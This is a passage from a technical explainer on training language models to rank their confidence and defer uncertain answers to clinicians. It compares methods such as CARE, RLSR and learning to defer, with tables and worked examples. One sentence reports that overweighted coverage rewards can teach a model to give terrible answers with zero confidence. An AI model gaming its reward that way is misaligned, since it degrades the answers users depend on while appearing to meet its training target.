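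### Why coverage rose so much more than AURC improved

On three sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's coverage at 5% risk was 42.4% after CARE training and 0.8% after RLCR training, but its AURC was only about a third lower with CARE.

Tied confidence scores explain much of the contrast. On one of the three sets, Big-Math-Digits, the model trained with RLCR could release 0.1% of its answers at a risk of 15% and 68.3% at a risk of 20%. It must have given the same high score to a large group of answers with an error rate between those limits, and no threshold can release only part of such a group. A model trained only to answer correctly did worse. It used four different confidence values on this set, and every threshold left an error rate of at least 33.8%, so its coverage was zero even at a risk of 30%.

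Splitting one group of tied answers can produce a contrast about as large as the one in the experiment, as an invented example with similar numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 270 are wrong, and 680 of the answers, including 116 errors, have a confidence of .9. This group has an error rate of 17%, so coverage at a risk of 5% is zero. Now suppose better training splits the group into 400 answers at .95 (16 errors) and 280 at .85 (100 errors). The top 400 have an error rate of 4%, so coverage at a risk of 5% rises from 0% to 40%. AURC, with ties broken at random, falls from .189 to .121.

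The split has to reflect real information, since dividing the 680 answers at random would leave both halves with an error rate of about 17%. CARE seems to have added such information, because AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, rose from .678 to .837.

### What each reward contributes

Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the rewards one at a time and trained the model again. These are the results on mathematics:

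| Training | Coverage at 1% risk | At 5% risk | At 10% risk | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0% | 0.8% | 32.9% | .193 |
| CARE | 18.2% | 42.4% | 52.9% | .125 |
| CARE without the Brier reward | 3.0% | 40.3% | 55.8% | .121 |
| CARE without the uniqueness reward | 3.6% | 30.2% | 51.6% | .132 |
| CARE without the entropy reward | 0% | 20.1% | 37.5% | .147 |
| CARE without the coverage rewards | 0.6% | 16.3% | 33.3% | .193 |

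The last row shows the results of training with the rewards for varied scores but without the threshold-based coverage rewards. AURC is the same as for RLCR, but coverage at 5% risk is about 20 times higher. A system can therefore gain coverage at a strict risk limit by using more distinct scores, without improving AURC. The coverage rewards account for the better AURC and the rest of the coverage gain.

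Coverage at 1% risk is unstable. Removing the Brier reward reduced it from 18.2% to 3.0% while slightly improving AURC. A few confident errors can cause a change like that, so the 18.2% is weak evidence of the coverage a clinic with a 1% risk limit could expect.

Coverage also depends on the size of the pool. When the thresholds came from the 32 answers to a single question, coverage at a risk of 5% was zero. It was 42.4% with 384 answers to 12 questions, and 28.7% with 2,304 answers from the same training step. With a pool of 5,000 answers that included older ones, it fell to zero, probably because the model had changed since it gave the older answers. The zero coverage with the smallest pool fits the argument that a system needs comparisons across questions, though 32 answers may also be too few to estimate a threshold for a 5% risk.

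The benefit carried over only partly to other settings. After training on mathematics, coverage at 5% risk on general-knowledge and reasoning questions was 15.9%, against 4.9% for RLCR, but AURC was nearly the same (.377 and .387). With a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on mathematics was only 0.7% at 5% risk but 37.7% at 10% risk, while RLCR's coverage was zero at both.

CARE's scores can't be read as probabilities either. Even after the researchers corrected the scores with an increasing function fitted to 1,000 labeled examples, ECE on mathematics was .125, compared with .087 for RLCR. They also warn that if the coverage rewards have too much weight, the model can learn to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues proved that a Brier penalty with too much weight creates the same incentive.

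### Rewards based only on rank

Two other methods published in 2026 also reward order, and both had zero coverage at a risk of 5% when Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested versions of them on mathematics. RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward) comes from Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. It ranks a pool of 1,536 answers by confidence and gives each a weight that grows with its rank. A right answer earns its weight and a wrong answer loses it. For the answer in place *r* out of *N*, counting up from the least confident, the weight is

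1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1)

The weights come from the formula for AURC. In a pool of four, they are .25, .58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a wrong answer at the top counts about eight times as much as one at the bottom.

The published comparisons of RLSR and RLCR contradict each other. Each cell gives the AURC of a Qwen2.5 7B model on the kind of questions it trained on:

| Questions | Luo and colleagues: RLSR / RLCR | Rodriguez and Rohrbach: RLSR / RLCR |
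|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .24 / .26 | .217 / .193 |
| HotpotQA | .44 / .51 | .086 / .061 |

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the two groups used different versions of the dataset, which helps explain why their numbers are so far apart. It doesn't explain why RLSR is ahead in one column and behind in the other. Rodriguez and Rohrbach put the RLSR reward into their own training setup, which may not suit it, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

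The low coverage at strict limits is more believable because results from Luo and colleagues agree with it. In their tests on mathematics, the most confident tenth of RLSR's answers still had an average error rate of 21%. They also applied the model trained on HotpotQA to MedQA, with a target accuracy of 75%, choosing thresholds on 1,272 questions and testing them on 1,273 others. RLSR released 3.0% of its answers, of which 30 out of 38 (78.9%) were right, and RLCR released 1.4%, of which 13 out of 18 (72.2%) were right. At these rates, a clinic using either method would still have to read at least 97% of its messages. The released answers are too few to show that either method is more accurate.

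Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that RLSR does worse than CARE because ranks give less detailed feedback than distances from a threshold. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Like CARE's coverage reward, RLSR pushes scores toward the extremes, since any answer that is more likely right than wrong gains on average from a higher rank. CARE also has two rewards for varied scores, but their description of the RLSR version doesn't mention any. Removing just one of these, the entropy reward, cut CARE's coverage at 5% risk by more than half. A fairer test would add both rewards to RLSR.

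The other method is *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a separate model to state the confidence, so the training can't change the answers. The training favors scores that increase the correlation between two rankings of the questions, one by stated confidence and one by how often the model answers them correctly. *ORCE* reports better calibration and better prediction of errors with no loss of accuracy. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used this correlation as a reward but trained a single model to both answer and state its confidence, so the zero in their table is only weak evidence about ORCE as designed. They think the reward is weak because one answer barely affects a correlation over a whole pool.

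### A ranking loss within one question

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model gives eight answers with confidence scores, and a loss compares every right answer with every wrong one:

loss = max(0, .05 − (*c*(right) − *c*(wrong)))

If the right answer has a confidence of .80 and the wrong one .78, the loss is .03. If the gap is at least .05, the loss is zero. A second loss requires confidence to fall when the image is blurred or otherwise damaged. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, with clean and damaged images:

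| Model | Ordinary training: accuracy / ECE | With the ranking loss | With both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 43.8% / .359 | 55.7% / .336 | 54.4% / .311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 51.4% / .329 | 54.4% / .340 | 58.0% / .294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.6% / .330 | 65.6% / .340 | 63.4% / .284 |

The ranking loss raised accuracy in all three models but slightly worsened ECE in the two Qwen models. The Qwen figures look suspicious. In both models, the ranking loss raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points, and ECE and the Brier score by exactly .010 each, on clean, mildly damaged and badly damaged images. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce 18 differences that match so well, so these rows need checking before anyone relies on them.

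Cui and colleagues measure accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, none of which shows by itself whether confidence ranks answers better. Even a ranking loss of zero would not guarantee a useful order for deferral. On an easy question, a model could give its right answer a confidence of .70 and its wrong answer .60. On a hard question, it could give its right answer .95 and its wrong answer .85. The loss would be zero for both questions, but the wrong answer to the hard question (.85) would still rank above the right answer to the easy one (.70).

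## From an order to a decision to defer

A clinic that has ranked its model's answers still has to decide how many to release. If the clinician has time for a fixed number of messages, that number determines how many answers to release, and the order is enough, as in the ten-answer example. If the clinic instead weighs errors against the clinician's time, it has to know how likely each answer is to be wrong.

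### Errors, referrals and their costs

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a referral *d*, and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. Then

- expected cost of releasing the answer: 1 − *p*
- expected cost of referring it: *d*

Chow's rule from 1970 is to refer whenever 1 − *p* > *d*, because referring then has a lower expected loss than answering. If the clinician also gets a share *h* of referred cases wrong, the expected loss from a referral is *d* + *h*, and the clinic should refer only when 1 − *p* > *d* + *h*. With *d* = .1 and *h* = .05, it refers answers with a chance of error above 15%.

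With *d* = .1 and a clinician who makes no errors, the rule releases the eight answers in the ten-answer example that have a stated confidence of .95 or .90 and refers the other two. Two of the released answers are wrong, so the total loss is 2.2 (2 for the errors and .2 for the referrals). Referring all ten would have given a loss of 1.0. The rule is sound when given true probabilities, but the stated scores are too high.

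The comparison-based order could do better than either. Its first four answers are right, and releasing only those gives a loss of .6. But the clinic can find that cutoff only by checking the answers, because the order doesn't show where the errors begin.

### Two batches with the same order

Suppose all ten answers in one batch are right and all ten in another are wrong. The model may still make the same comparisons in both, since each comparison shows only which of two answers the model is more confident in. A rule that uses only the comparisons must then release the same number of answers from each batch, and no number is best for both. At *d* = .1, releasing eight gives a loss of .2 in the good batch and 8.2 in the bad one, while releasing none gives a loss of 1.0 in both.

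In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats B depends only on θ(A) − θ(B). Adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so more comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores. The light penalty that Shrivastava and colleagues add centers the scores on zero, and Elo keeps their average at the starting value of 1000. Both are conventions, like the fixed total of points in a forced ranking of values.

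*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reads an absolute level of confidence into such scores. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. To look for it in models, the researchers averaged rescaled Elo and TrueSkill scores for each programming language, subtracted the model's accuracy in that language, and called the difference overconfidence.

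Suppose a model is right on 90% of Python questions and 30% of COBOL questions, and its comparisons correctly favor Python. After rescaling, the average scores might be .60 for Python and .40 for COBOL. Subtracting accuracy gives −.30 for Python and +.10 for COBOL, so the model seems overconfident on COBOL, where it is less accurate. This pattern appears whenever the average scores vary less between languages than accuracy does. How much the averages vary depends partly on the questions with the lowest and highest scores, which the rescaling sets to 0 and 1.

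The study's correlations don't solve the problem. Its tables define overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, leaving out accuracy, and report a rank correlation of +.78 between overestimation and accuracy. Read literally, this means overestimation grows with skill, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The tables also give identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models. A p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship. With six models, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of about .003, so the reported .00000002 can't be right for the models. The study also found overconfidence in rare languages when it used the models' stated scores, which do have a fixed scale. Its conclusion may therefore be correct, but only these absolute scores support it.

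### Reference questions

A clinic could restore the missing level by comparing every new answer with the same set of old ones:

1. The clinic chooses, say, 20 past messages with the model's answers, from very safe to very doubtful, and keeps this set fixed.
2. Clinicians grade the model's answers to a few hundred other past messages.
3. The model compares each graded answer with all 20 references, and a program counts how many it beats.
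4. The program fits a function from this count to the share of answers that were right.
5. When a new message arrives, the model compares its answer with the references, and the function turns the count into a probability.

The grades in step 2 supply the level. For step 4, a logistic function has only two numbers to fit, so it needs few graded answers, but it assumes a particular S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of right answers never falls as the count rises. With invented data, it works like this:

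| References beaten | Right answers among graded cases | Share right | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 12 of 30 | .40 | .40 |
| 6–10 | 21 of 30 | .70 | .68 |
| 11–15 | 20 of 30 | .67 | .68 |
| 16–20 | 29 of 30 | .97 | .97 |

The share falls slightly from the second row to the third, so the method merges those rows. At *d* = .1, the clinic would release only answers that beat at least 16 references.

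Fixed references also let the clinic rank a message that arrives alone. During an outbreak of an unfamiliar illness, more answers should rank below the references in confidence, and the clinic would refer more messages. This works only if the model is less sure of its answers about the new illness, so it won't catch answers that are confidently wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this design for a model's confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues compared questions only with others from the same batch, without reference questions. A test would have to compare the design with an obvious alternative, fitting the same kind of function to the model's stated scores. The alternative needs the same graded answers but only one call per message, instead of the 20 that the references need. The references are worth the extra calls only if the comparisons rank answers better than the stated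 scores do. The clinic would also have to repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

### How many graded cases a risk limit takes

In the table above, 29 of the 30 answers in the top row are right, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as 15%. A clinic that wants to promise an error rate below 5% needs more evidence.

Suppose the clinic fixes a threshold, grades *n* answers that clear it, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5% or higher, the probability of this would be at most .95ⁿ, which is .051 for 58 answers and .049 for 59. With 59 error-free answers, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. It needs 93 answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are. For a 1% limit at the same confidence, it needs 299 error-free answers. Only answers that clear the threshold count, so at 40% coverage the clinic has to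 collect about 148 cases to get 59.

The calculation assumes that the clinic chose the threshold before seeing the grades. If the clinic tries many thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold is more likely to have passed by luck. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three interfaces that return a probability for each of a fixed list of options, using requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. They show that with 50 candidate thresholds, a 5% error limit and 90% confidence, the simplest correction requires 122 error-free answers, compared with 45 for a single threshold. A less demanding method starts at the highest threshold, moves down and stops at the first one that fails its test.

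The table shows how often the second method found an acceptable threshold for a language, in repeated random samples:

| Graded requests per language | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

When the method finds no threshold, the system has to refer every request. Without such a test, thresholds that kept the observed error rate within 5% on the graded requests let it exceed 5% on new ones about half of the time. This is expected because these thresholds leave no margin for chance differences between the graded and new requests.

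*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a condition that needs fewer cases. Its models judged which of two chat replies people had preferred, and uncertain judgments were withheld. For a risk limit α, a threshold qualifies if the number of accepted judgments is at least (errors + 1)/α. At α = 5%, 20 accepted judgments with no errors are enough. The paper's theorem states that the error rate among accepted judgments on new cases is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets.

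That can't be true in general. Suppose the uncertainty score is uninformative, and 6% of the judgments are wrong at every threshold. Twenty judgments in a row will be free of errors 29% of the time, and in those cases the method will accept new judgments, 6% of which are wrong. In the experiments, the error rate averaged .097 to .099 over 1,000 random splits, just under the limit of .10, so many single splits probably exceeded the limit. A clinic has only one set of graded cases, so the stricter test suits it better.

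### New kinds of cases and mixed groups

Even a properly tested threshold applies only to cases like the graded ones. *XDecideBench* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% risk on English data and applied them to other languages. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French for the six models it could assess. On the voice-assistant requests, risk stayed near the target but coverage fell. One model, Jev, released 46.8% of its decisions in English and 10.8% in Swahili. A clinic would notice the extra referrals at once but might miss the extra errors until someone checked.

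An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. If a clinic releases 900 English answers with 36 errors and 100 Swahili answers with 14, its overall error rate is 5%, but Swahili speakers get a wrong answer 14% of the time. In the study by Yao and colleagues, a single threshold of .9 mostly led to few errors but unequal coverage across languages. OpenAI's interface handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. It recognized a request for the time in all three languages, but with a probability of .98 in English, .52 in Swahili and .30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker got an automatic answer. The interface's ECE did not differ detectably between English and any other language.

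Among requests that the three interfaces classified correctly in both languages, the difference between languages in how often they handled the requests was 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Translating the requests into English reduced it to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Fitting a separate threshold for each language to the same 5% risk still left English coverage 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages.

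Rescaling confidence scores can't repair a poor ranking. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open-weight models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of .82 in English and .60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate in an African language as low as its overall error rate in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed it to answer 50.8%. A logistic correction for each language lowered ECE from .43 to about .05 but left coverage at 7.5%, because it didn't change the order of the answers.

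Models may rank answers poorly in the African languages because their confidence is less informative there, or because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were also less accurate in the African languages at nearly every level of difficulty. Neither Grimbly nor Yao and colleagues asked models to compare answers, so it is unknown whether comparisons would rank the answers better.

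### Thresholds fitted to the wrong labels

Grimbly points out that his 7.6%, like other figures for coverage at a fixed risk, comes from choosing the best threshold after seeing which answers were right. The remedy is to keep a separate set of graded cases for the final check of the threshold.

The grades can also be wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) fitted corrections to stated confidence using an automatic grader that accepts only exact matches with the reference answer. This grader rejects right answers that are worded differently, so the corrected scores were too low. According to human grades, the corrections that had looked best made the system accept 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 at a threshold of .8, while rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. The gap was smaller on a second set of questions. A clinic that used such a grader would refer many messages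 to its clinicians that the model had answered correctly.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A clinic could also tell the model its threshold and let the model decide whether to defer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) suggests adding a confidence target *t* to test questions, with the same payoffs as in BAS: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), so a model gains by answering only when it is more than *t* sure. In Chow's rule, *t* is 1 − *d*. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it follows this answering policy at every target. Anyone can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking for a confidence score.

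Current models mostly don't follow such instructions well. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty rose. At high penalties, results were much better when a threshold was applied to their stated confidence afterwards. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that models did use their confidence when told to abstain below a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews further experiments in which the wording of the option to abstain mattered more than the penalty. It also cites evidence that models choose better when the prompt separates answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs.

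Training can make a model respond to the target, but an earlier attempt failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how it normalized rewards. A common training method samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Right and wrong answers receive rewards of 1 and −1 at a target of .5, and 1 and −9 at a target of .9. If half of the answers are right, both pairs become +1 and −1 after the division, so the model can't learn that errors are worse at the higher target. Without the division, the second pair becomes +5 and −5, so errors are still penalized more at the higher target.

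He and colleagues removed the division and gradually reduced the rewards at high targets, where very large penalties can make training unstable. As the target rose from .1 to .9, their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model responds to the target, but 81% is well short of the 90% that the user asked for. A clinic would still have to measure the risk at each target on its own cases.

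### Deferring to a larger model

A small model can pass doubtful cases to a larger one. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), models judged whether students had explained a mathematical idea correctly, in 2,100 cases that experts had also judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its confidence with each judgment, and cases where its confidence fell below a threshold went to Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was .783 for Haiku alone, .819 for Opus alone and .802 for the combination. The combination closed about half of the small gap between the models and cost 76% less than Opus alone. Burleigh chose the threshold after simulating every one on these same cases, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

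How well this arrangement works depends on how well the small model's confidence ranks its judgments. Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of .857. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave only three different confidence values, with an AUROC of .678, and no threshold made the combination of the two Gemini models perform nearly as well as the larger one alone.

Comparisons fit poorly here because the small model has to be cheap. Fifteen comparisons per decision would make it read 30 student conversations. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token as the large model, this costs as much as having the large model read the conversation three times, not counting the large model's reasoning.

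### Learning to defer

So far the human's error rate *h* has been the same for every case. If it varies, the clinic should refer a case when the model's chance of error exceeds *d* plus the human's chance of error on that case. If the number of referrals is fixed, the clinic should refer the cases where the human's chance of error is furthest below the model's.

Mozannar and Sontag's method from 2020 learns this comparison from past cases with a known right answer and the human's own answer. It adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and trains the model to minimize

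−log *g*(right answer) − [human was right] × log *g*(defer)

Here *g* is the probability that the model assigns to each entry on the list, and the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary training loss for a classifier. The second rewards deferral only on cases the human got right.

With enough data, the best *g*(defer) is proportional to the human's chance of being right, and the best *g* for each answer is proportional to that answer's chance of being right. In the earlier drug-dose example, the model's answer has a 90% chance of being right and the pharmacist has a 99% chance. The chances for all the possible answers add up to 1, and adding the pharmacist's .99 makes 1.99. Dividing by 1.99 gives .45 for the model's answer and .50 for deferring, so the system defers. For the rash, the model's answer has a 60% chance and the human has a 55% chance,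 which gives .39 and .35, so the system keeps the model's answer.

The method needs a record of what the human would have answered on each training case, including easy ones that a clinic would normally never refer.

### Choosing a format

Comparisons can break ties between scores. Suppose a clinician can read 300 of 1,000 messages. The model gives 550 answers a score above .90, 200 a score of exactly .90, and 250 a lower score. The clinic refers the 250 lowest-scoring answers to the clinician and has to pick 50 more from the 200 tied answers. Comparing each tied answer with ten others takes 2,000 calls, while comparing the whole batch this way would take 10,000.

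If 30 of the tied answers are wrong, picking 50 at random catches 7.5 errors on average. Using comparisons with an AUROC of .65 within this group to pick the 50 would catch about 12, assuming normally distributed scores. But the model may have no further information about answers it scored equally. A clinic can check this on past answers with the same score before running the comparisons.

| Situation | Suitable format | What else the system needs |
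|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of referrals, few tied scores | Stated score | Nothing more if the human is about equally accurate on all cases |
| Fixed number of referrals, many ties at the cutoff | Stated score first, then comparisons among the tied answers | A check that comparisons separate right from wrong within the ties |
| Messages that arrive one at a time | Stated score | Graded cases to turn scores into probabilities |
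| Known costs of errors and referrals | Stated score | Graded cases, and the human's error rate |
| Strict limit on risk | Any score that ranks answers well | At least 59 error-free accepted answers for a 5% limit at 95% confidence |
| Comparisons rank clearly better, and the clinic needs probabilities | Comparisons with fixed reference questions (untested) | Graded cases compared with the same references |
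| Several languages or patient groups | Stated score, after translation where it helps | Graded cases and a risk check for each group |
| Small model backed by a large one | Stated score in the same reply | A large model that does better on the cases it receives |
| Human accuracy that varies by case | Learning to defer | Past answers from both the model and the human |
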